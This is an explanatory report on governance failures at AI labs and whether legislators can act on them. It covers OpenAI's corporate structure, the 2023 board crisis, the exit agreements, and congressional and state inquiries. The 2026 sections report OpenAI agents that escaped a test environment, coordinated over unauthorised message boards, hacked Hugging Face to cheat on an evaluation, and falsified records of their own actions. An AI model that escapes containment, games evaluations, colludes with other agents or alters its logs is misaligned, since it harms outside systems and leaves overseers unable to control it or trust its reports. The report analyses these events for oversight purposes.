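# From governance failures at AI labs to legislation, and whether lawmakers can act on them

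## How AI labs govern themselves and what a statute adds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. AI labs are the companies that develop these models, and the most prominent are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Statutes tend to call them "frontier developers" and to define them by the amount of computation used to train their models. California's 2025 law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

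For most of their history, AI labs have set their own rules for handling the dangers of their models. Since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days, a series of incidents at the labs has led some lawmakers, former employees and researchers to argue that frontier models need their own statute. To write one, a legislature has to establish what went wrong inside a private company, which requires knowing what should have prevented it.

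Labs rely on three layers of control. The corporate form determines whose interests the directors serve and who can replace them. The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and can overrule management. The safety framework is a set of published rules that specify which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. The arrangement is self-governance when no outside body can enforce any of it.

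### What OpenAI's board could do in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the billions of dollars it wanted for computing. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times their money and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

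According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit exercised control through a small company it wholly owned. That company was the general partner of the partnership in which staff and investors held their stakes, and it also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft was a minority owner. That subsidiary's operating agreement warned investors that it might never make a profit and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

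On paper, the board could do almost anything. It could dismiss the chief executive, hold back a product or spend all the revenue on research. Investors and staff could not vote it out, but they could leave. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered him a job and almost all the employees threatened to resign. Both had money at stake, since the company was worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion at the time, and Aprill and colleagues suggest reading the employees' protest with that in mind. The board kept its legal power throughout, but that power was of little use if exercising it meant losing the staff.

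Few outsiders could help or correct the board. Delaware's attorney general could act to protect the charity's purposes, though the professors call the state "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. California's attorney general might have had a claim over assets held there. Directors who had lost their seats might have been able to sue, but it was unclear whether anyone else could.

### The conversion to a public benefit corporation

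In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, arguing that investors providing the amount of capital it now needed wanted conventional shares. The plan would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit to run charitable programmes without control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the proposal. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025), and the business became a public benefit corporation on 28 October.

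A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The duty is weak, because a director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, not the people the public purpose is meant to benefit, and the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

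A Delaware court ruled on these duties for the first time on 29 July 2026. It dismissed the claims against directors who had negotiated a financing that would raise two investors' holding in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that boards that inform themselves and have no conflict of interest should have wide protection. A board can therefore put safety before profit, or profit before safety, without much fear of its shareholders.

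OpenAI's directors have less freedom than that, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the company's recapitalization. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms.

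The comparison below draws mainly on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | Appointment and removal of directors; approval of safety and security decisions |
| Mission against profit | Mission first in all matters | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
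| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No separate right |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

Not For Private Gain rated the outcome well above the December 2024 plan and well below what the nonprofit had before. Its main concern was that the nonprofit's and the company's boards had nearly the same members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every director of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, also joined the company's board, except the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems' aims in line with human intentions, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. The Foundation made him, like Kolter, only an observer at the company.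 Other shareholders also gained the power to remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

Critics disagree about how much control the nonprofit still has over OpenAI. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", since he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) take the legal power more seriously in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Because that power rests on a special class of share, the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. But they add that the company's articles don't define "safety and security decisions". Both criticisms can be true, but the missing definition matters more for lawmakers because a veto with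 no defined scope is hard for an outsider to enforce.

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation, but an independent trust appoints four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to work through the directors it appoints (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

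### Safety frameworks

Day-to-day decisions of that sort fall under a lab's safety framework. Several labs began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that have kept that promise, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR found in 2024 that every framework it studied relied on capability thresholds. The lab names an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model has it.

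A framework's quality depends on its tests and on who acts on the results. Tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarises the 2026 edition of an international scientific review. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), on an earlier instalment of the same review, adds that implementation "can be mixed". At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether the model is safe to release. The safety committee above him may step in but is not required to.

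### Three kinds of governance failure

A governance failure occurs when one of a lab's own controls (its board, rules, channels for staff or duty to inform outsiders) does not work as intended. There are three kinds.

Sometimes a board cannot control management. It may lack the information it needs, or it may have the power to act but be unable to prevent its decision from being reversed, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

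Sometimes a company silences staff who would report a danger, or drops its own commitments once they become expensive. OpenAI dropped its cap on profits and its promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit when it restructured. That is a mild case, since the company did it openly and two attorneys general had a year to object. In *Musk v. Altman* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Teodora Groza cites a less formal case, in which OpenAI disbanded its alignment team in early 2026 while facing lawsuits that accused it of releasing models too fast.

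AI companies sometimes lose control of their systems, or are slow to disclose that they have. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

Not every technical accident is a failure of governance. Labs run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and if a model misbehaves in one and the lab notices and records it, that is a sign that the control works. An accident is a governance failure if a safeguard against the hazard did not hold, if the lab knew of the hazard and had no safeguard, or if people who knew what had happened did not tell those they had a duty to tell. The Hugging Face intrusion meets the first condition, since the sealed environment was the safeguard. Whether OpenAI disclosed it soon enough is a separate question of fact. Accidents caused by hazards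 that nobody had foreseen are harder to classify. The first is mostly evidence about the state of the science, but a second of the same sort is evidence about the lab if it did not change its practices after the first.

This definition misses risky decisions that a lab's own rules allow. If OpenAI's chief executive released a model against his advisers' recommendation, he would be within the company's rules, and no control would have failed. A lab can follow its own procedures exactly and still run a risk that the public would not accept, so the case for a statute does not rest on failures alone.

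### What a statute can add

Most basically, a statute adds a duty that only a legislature can repeal, whereas a lab can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The labs still write the content, so the law creates a lasting duty to have a framework but does not set any particular standard of safety.

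A statute can also give outsiders more information about a lab. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed", Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, because companies need not publish much. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose only every two years, and only to its stockholders. Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office, and other laws could require an independent audit. A statute can also set penalties, which a public authority can seek without owning 2% of the company. Finally, it can protect employees who speak up, as SB 53 does, because they are often the only people able to notice that a lab has departed from its rules.

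California obtained some of this from OpenAI without a new law. Their memorandum binds the company, can be enforced in court, and ends only if both sides agree in writing. But it covers no other lab, and the attorney general had the leverage to get it because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure.

Within a week of Altman's dismissal, Michael Wade and David Bach, professors at the business school IMD, concluded that the stakes in AI are too high to wait and see whether private governance works (Wade and Bach, 2023). They grant that it often suits a fast-moving technology better than heavy-handed intervention. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a more cautious approach that starts with disclosure and gathers evidence for later rules. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill in the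 California State Assembly, while Anthropic supported it.

Groza, by contrast, doubts that rules about products can affect the most important decisions, on what to research and when to slow down, because companies make them long before a product reaches the market. She wants the law to intervene in how companies are run, through compulsory safety boards with independent experts, observers appointed by a regulator, or a special share that gives a public authority a say. Her argument is strongest for boards that cannot control management. Disclosure and whistleblower protection may reveal a conflict between the board and management sooner, but they give directors no more power over a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep.

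### How a bill becomes law

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, a committee examines it, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so sponsors often try to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization. States follow much the same process, with a governor in place of the president. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a less strict bill, a year later. In the European Union, the Commission, which is the executive, proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend it until they agree on one text. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly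 in every member state. In the US, valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved the field for federal law. Congress can use this power, called preemption, to replace state rules with a federal standard or simply to remove them.

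## Finding out what happened inside a lab

The evidence of whether a lab's controls worked is mostly emails, test logs and board minutes, and the lab holds nearly all of it. Lawmakers can seek it in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the lab can refuse.

### What each channel can compel

| Channel | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Nothing, unless a law requires disclosure | The company picks the facts and the date |
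| Letter from members of Congress | Nothing | The company can answer late, in part or not at all |
| Staff disclosure | Nothing | Staff risk their jobs and money, and each has seen only part of the company |
| Congressional hearing | Truthful answers from the witnesses who attend | Questioning is short, and the witnesses have often left the lab |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | The majority party controls it, and enforcement is slow |
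| Agency or state investigation | Documents and testimony | It is confidential while it runs and covers only possible breaches of existing law |
| Outside review | Only what the lab agrees to show | The lab sets the scope |
| Lawsuit | Documents and testimony | It can take years, and the parties choose the questions |

Any member of Congress can write to a company, so most inquiries begin with a letter. The company has no duty to reply. Knowingly making a false statement in reply to a committee's inquiry is a crime, but giving an incomplete answer usually isn't. Letters still have some use because they put precise questions on the public record, and a company may be embarrassed to leave them unanswered.

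Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually issues them, and members of the minority can only ask for documents or testimony. If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold it in contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, or Congress can ask a court to order compliance. These cases can last longer than the two-year Congress that began them.

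The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also order companies to hand over documents and go to court if they refuse. State attorneys general have similar powers under state law. But if a lab departs from its own safety framework, these offices can act only if the departure also broke an existing law, for example by deceiving customers. They also keep most of what they collect confidential. A congressional committee can get material from the FTC's files, but a single member has no such right.

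### November 2023: the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

The outside directors depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. Toner later said they had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, as Anderson reported in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). She also said that several executives had come to the board with complaints about Altman and that many had been afraid to do so. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside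 directors. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The four directors planning the dismissal told almost nobody because they feared what Altman would do if he found out.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman on a video call. Its public statement gave a single reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

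On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. By then investors were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed, and late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

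Within hours, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs. On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening mass resignation. Sutskever signed it too and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

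During those five days, the directors never publicly explained what Altman had been less than candid about. A lawmaker following the news had one sentence from the board and a denial from a manager who wanted Altman back as chief executive.

The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, the day Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the underlying evidence. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

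Toner gave her account in late May 2024, six months after the dismissal. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice". Toner gave more details on a podcast, according to Anderson's summary. Besides the ChatGPT release, she said, Altman had not told the board about his interest in OpenAI's venture capital fund. She said a board meant to provide independent oversight could not work if it could not trust the chief executive, its main source of information about the company.

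Taylor and Summers replied within days in the same magazine. They quoted WilmerHale's finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", and added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust, and Toner described one too, but they disagree about whether it had anything to do with safety. A board that doubts what its chief executive tells it cannot check the safety of a product, so the directors could have had a safety problem even if no particular product prompted them to act. Whether their doubts were justified depends on specific conversations and documents. The public cannot settle that from a summary the company published or from the memories of a director who lost her seat. Taylor and Summers also had an interest in the answer, since they had joined the board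 as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

Congress did little to find out more. Toner did not testify to a Senate subcommittee until ten months after the event, and the sworn account of Sutskever's memo came from a private lawsuit nearly two years after it.

### 2024: exit agreements and letters to OpenAI

Employees leaving OpenAI in early 2024 received an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. If they refused to sign or broke its terms, they could lose the equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. The agreement was confidential, so those who signed could not warn others about it.

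Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the terms in mid-May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign and was willing to say so. Altman said he had not known about the provision on earned equity and was embarrassed by it. A few days later Piper published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power to take back equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it gave the public evidence beyond his own account. On 23 May OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

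The story broke as senior safety staff were leaving OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team on the long-term control of AI, resigned that week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on 17 May that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another former employee later said that OpenAI had hurried safety work on its GPT-4o model to meet the 13 May launch date.

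On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. The signatories asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help them much because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

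In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets and forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the financial rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The SEC had power over these contracts, but nobody could have brought it a complaint that a model was unsafe to release unless investors had been misled.

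Five senators then wrote to Altman on 22 July, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote separately on 1 August. On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, sent the longest set of questions and asked for answers by 22 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

Warren and Trahan used much of their letter to test Kwon's assurances. He had written that OpenAI opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for staff to raise safety concerns. They asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether anyone had suffered for using it. Kwon had also written that the employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan requested every version of the handbook since January 2022 and asked which prevailed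 if it conflicted with the employment contract.

They also wanted a list of every time a product had bypassed safety review, and a chart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. In one case that was already public, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, in a version of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press took up the story. Other questions concerned Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, and whether a planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models, would let the institute delay a release.

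Almost none of this required technical expertise, because the questions were about procedure and money. A staff member with legal training could have drafted them from the newspapers, and that is largely what happened. The footnotes cite mostly press reports, and the text even places the open letter of 4 June "last month". But only OpenAI had the answers, and the two lawmakers had no power to demand them.

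On 17 September 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, heard from four insiders: Toner, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, and Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Google and Meta. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His sworn, firsthand account gave the senators new information and was more useful than anything in the companies' public statements. But Saunders had left OpenAI in February and Toner had lost her board seat the previous November, so neither could tell the senators whether the company had since fixed the problem.

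### 2026: the breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke out of a test meant to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which could carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents had been communicating with each other through unauthorised message boards since May 2026.

Outsiders could date the attack itself fairly precisely because Hugging Face had its own records. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and found that they had been active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face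 Hack* (2026).

OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at the company, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. METR took no payment and published the assessment on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* gives the main findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was being scored.

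The reviewers also found that the evidence was not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though METR described this as small in scale. Because there was so much material, the reviewers used AI to help analyse it, and they warned that they could not rule out errors.

The reviewers' remit was narrow. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, although the message boards were older and the agents' access to OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that week. They did not examine how OpenAI had run its investigation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that they could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic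 representative from Texas, told Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the records. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Casar is right that the two are different, but the reviewers still made public far more than Congress had obtained by then.

They did not determine when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving, which is the most important fact for judging the company's conduct. Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew and "let the evaluations continue anyway". According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it became aware of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that agents had escaped.

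Those two verbs describe different failures. If staff saw the signs and carried on, someone decided to accept the risk, whereas if nobody saw them, the monitoring did not work. Some people at OpenAI may also have noticed one agent's odd behaviour without realising how far it had spread, in which case both accounts are partly true. OpenAI holds the staff messages and monitoring alerts that would show what happened.

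### Official inquiries into the 2026 incidents

House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August. Mother Jones reports that the company provided only some of them, on 31 August. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September with a six-page letter to Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that the letter contained 16 questions and a request for records, due on 1 October. Hawley asked why testing had continued, and asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

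Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI the next day to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. OpenAI's spokesman answered both senators' inquiries by pointing to the investigation and the "detailed report" the company had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He was speaking to the press, not replying to Hawley's 16 questions, but he still referred senators who doubted the company's account back to that account.

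Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, one day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers, so it could not count on having them. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to do it. He asked the government and the companies to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Several senators agreed, but Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

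By then, agencies with the power to demand documents were investigating. A senior FTC official told Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs over potential dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the FTC investigation the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. Iowa's attorney general was leading a group of 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that sought information from OpenAI about the breach. The FTC's inquiry covers the whole industry, so it could let the commission compare labs, which an inquiry into OpenAI alone would not allow.

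California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the breach and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation.

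California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Congress did not have the larger figure. If it is right, lawmakers who relied on the company's disclosures knew of about a third of the cases. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The count also depends heavily on what OpenAI classes as a loss of control, and no court has tested the allegation. OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the state was singling it out over something every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

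The public learned of some of the other incidents through OpenAI's own review of its models' behaviour. In late September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau. California also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and Australian government websites. OpenAI was late to notify Australia of an incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the matter came up at a hearing in Sydney.

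California alleges that on 20 September, after the breach, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, a large improvement on hearing from the victim days later. But the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, which suggests that the company had not yet connected detection to an automatic stop.

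In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google made disclosures similar to OpenAI's, and Reuters reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was investigating numerous cases in which its agents had broken into commercial and government systems. This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is common to the industry. It also makes labs harder to compare, because a lab that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look.

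Staff played a smaller part than in 2024. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the two companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. His warning got senators' attention, but it was a judgement about the companies' priorities and did not establish what either had known about a particular incident.

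### How long the facts took to come out

| Fact | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | 17 November 2023 | The same day | OpenAI's board |
| Toner's detailed reasons for it | Before 17 November 2023 | Late May 2024 | Toner |
| GPT-4 test in India without approval | 2022 | June 2024 | A former employee, through the press |
| OpenAI's power to take back equity | April 2023 or earlier | May 2024 | Former employees and Vox |
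| Breach of Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the breach | 9–13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Agents' use of message boards since May | From May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research |
| More than 50 further losses of control (alleged) | By November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | California |

The basic facts of the Hugging Face breach came out within days, whereas the public took more than a year to learn of the unapproved test in India or the terms on equity. OpenAI could not have kept the breach to itself, because Hugging Face was another company with its own servers and records and a reason to tell its customers. The faster disclosure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had become much more open. When an incident stayed inside OpenAI or involved only its own staff, the public waited months or years to learn of it,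 and might still not know about the exit agreements if Kokotajlo had signed his.

Lawmakers depended most on the company's own account in the 2023 case. Apart from what the former directors said, they had only a review that the new board commissioned and summarised. They depended on it least over the exit agreements, because Piper could publish the documents. The 2026 evidence falls in between. Hugging Face's logs are independent of OpenAI, but they cover only what the agents did after reaching Hugging Face. For events inside OpenAI, METR worked from the company's transcripts, and California's count of incidents comes from what the company told investigators. Even a subpoena yields only what the company has recorded, which is a serious limit if its monitoring missed things or its agents altered the logs.

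Technical skill made a difference only in 2026, when specialists were needed to reconstruct the agents' behaviour from thousands of transcripts. Congress could get that skill from METR, but not the power to see records that METR had not been shown. In all three years, OpenAI could decline the requests that members of Congress sent it. Democrats will gain the committees' subpoena power on 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is tracking what members say they will investigate. Other subjects will compete with OpenAI for the committees' time, since recent entries include Google's treatment of schools that switch off its AI features and the evasion of export controls on Nvidia's chips.

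## Judging whether an episode is a case for legislation

Once lawmakers know roughly what happened at a lab, they have to decide whether it calls for a new law. People who think it does usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Labs make decisions that can have large effects on people outside the company.
2. Labs set up self-governance to protect those people.
3. The episode shows that self-governance gives way under commercial pressure.
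4. No existing law fills the gap.
5. Lawmakers therefore need to pass a statute.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow unless we also assume that a statute would do better. "A statute" could mean anything from a duty to publish documents to a licence requirement for training any model. Most people who made the argument in 2023 and 2024 left open both what kind of statute they meant and whether it would do better.

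### European and American reactions in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the EU was in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act. The talks had stalled over foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for them, while France, Germany and Italy did not. In mid-November the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in protest at the three governments' position.

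On 20 November, while OpenAI was still in turmoil, a joint paper by the three governments came to light. It supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*, the governments held that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself, and they wanted rules under which European developers could grow and compete. An unnamed member of the Parliament's team called the paper "a declaration of war". California's SB 53 later did something partly similar to mandatory self-regulation through its use of safety frameworks.

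Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, used Altman's dismissal to argue for binding rules, saying it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Reuters, *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023). He said this when Altman seemed to be moving to Microsoft, which he never joined. Benifei's argument still holds, because a promise that depends on one person is unreliable if that person can lose his job over a weekend. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, told Reuters that the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few companies made regulation necessary.

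There is little sign that the crisis changed anyone's mind. Benifei's side already wanted binding rules, and the three governments continued to support self-regulation during the crisis. The final AI Act did include binding rules for the most capable models, but that doesn't prove that events at OpenAI were the reason.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that he saw more need than ever for Congress to set "some rules of the road" for the risks of AI, but he did not say which rules.

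Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University, argued in GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* that companies alone cannot legitimately govern powerful AI, because deciding which risks a society should accept takes public research and public policy. If she is right, even a lab with a perfectly functioning board should not make these decisions by itself, and OpenAI's troubles merely illustrate the point. Asked what she would do if she were still in the Parliament, she said she would have worked on regulation "before, during, and after this drama".

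Schaake also worried that people would draw the opposite lesson. She feared that OpenAI's failed attempt to give investors less power than they have in an ordinary company would discredit the idea.

### Toner and McCauley's argument

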